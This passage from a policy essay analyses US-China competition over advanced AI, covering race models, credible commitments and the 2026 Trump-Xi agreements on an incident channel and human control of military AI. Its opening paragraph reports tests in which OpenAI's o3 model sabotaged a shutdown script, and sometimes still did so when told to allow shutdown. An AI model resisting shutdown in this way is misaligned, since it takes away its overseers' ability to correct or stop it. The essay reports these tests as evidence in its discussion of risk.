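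Some of Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence is a reason not to put *c* near zero. In a section that they say the AI model Claude largely wrote, they describe tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still got around the script in 7 of 100 runs. The tests were contrived and are weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. But Dodge and Hochberg take them as a reason to control the spread of the most advanced AI, and it is odd to conclude from this that the United States should go as quickly as possible.

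### Can a leader reassure its rival?

A state that is behind in the AGI race may fear the leader's victory almost as much as a catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a preventive war is particularly plausible if the leader can't credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which runners-up in the race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Its designers observed that a trailing state would probably feel justified in attacking if no treaty protected other states' autonomy.

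A promise to respect the loser's sovereignty is hard to believe, because a state with complete dominance could break it without punishment. A promise that took effect before anyone had won would be more convincing. For example, the leader could accept limits on systems that might disable its rival's nuclear forces, or use chips whose guarantee processors the two sides had built together. A rival might believe these commitments because the leader would give up some of its advantage by making either one.

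Promises that make defeat less frightening may prevent a desperate attack, but they also make a race a little more acceptable to both sides. Aarne and Petrie score both conquest and extinction at 0, which they admit is unrealistic, since most governments would rather lose to other humans than die. If losing is worth 0.3 instead, the leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning and a *k* of 0 joins only when *c* is above 21 per cent, up from 17 per cent.

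### What have Trump and Xi agreed?

The two presidents met three times in 2026 before December. At the White House in September, they agreed to create a Super Intelligence Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Both governments announced the channel and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

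Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the same article. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

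After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. The narrower version would leave considerable room for AI in smaller operations, and perhaps in choosing targets for large ones. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

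The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention it. The state news agency reported only Xi's more general call to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on guardrails, but neither Xinhua's account nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks contains the phrase "minimum guardrails", so BigGo's report is weak evidence of a separate commitment.

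The United States kept its chip controls throughout. The Commerce Department tightened them again three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne. Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence.

| Measure | Binding? | Reciprocal? | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Dialogue | No published duty beyond meeting | Yes | Each side can see whether the other attends |
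| Incident channel | No published duty to warn | Yes | Only if an unreported incident leaks |
| Exchange of testing practices | No, an American expectation | Yes, if it happens | Partly |
| Humans in major military decisions | No published text | Yes, by the American account | No published method |
| American chip controls | Yes, on exporters under US law | No | Partly, through licences and investigations |

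The two governments have agreed on steps that do not affect the American lead. R Street had recommended much the same, and Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Powell would expect this, since neither state could easily use a phone line or a requirement for human sign-off to gain an advantage over the other. The chip rule does affect the lead, but it is unilateral and meant to preserve it.

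Fear of relative gains is one explanation, and Trump's wish to preserve American leadership supports it. But a government with a *k* of 0 would behave the same way if it was confident of winning and thought catastrophe unlikely. The leader in the first table refuses a treaty at 10 per cent without caring about its rival's score. The record so far is consistent with both explanations, but they call for different remedies. Better terms might satisfy a government worried about its lead, while one that doubts the danger would need evidence of it.

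Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where, according to AsiaOne, they may settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. They could also agree on a list of AI incidents that each side must report within a set number of days. Neither side would lose its lead by doing so. If one side failed to report an incident that later became public, the other would learn something about its reliability before either had given up any computing power.
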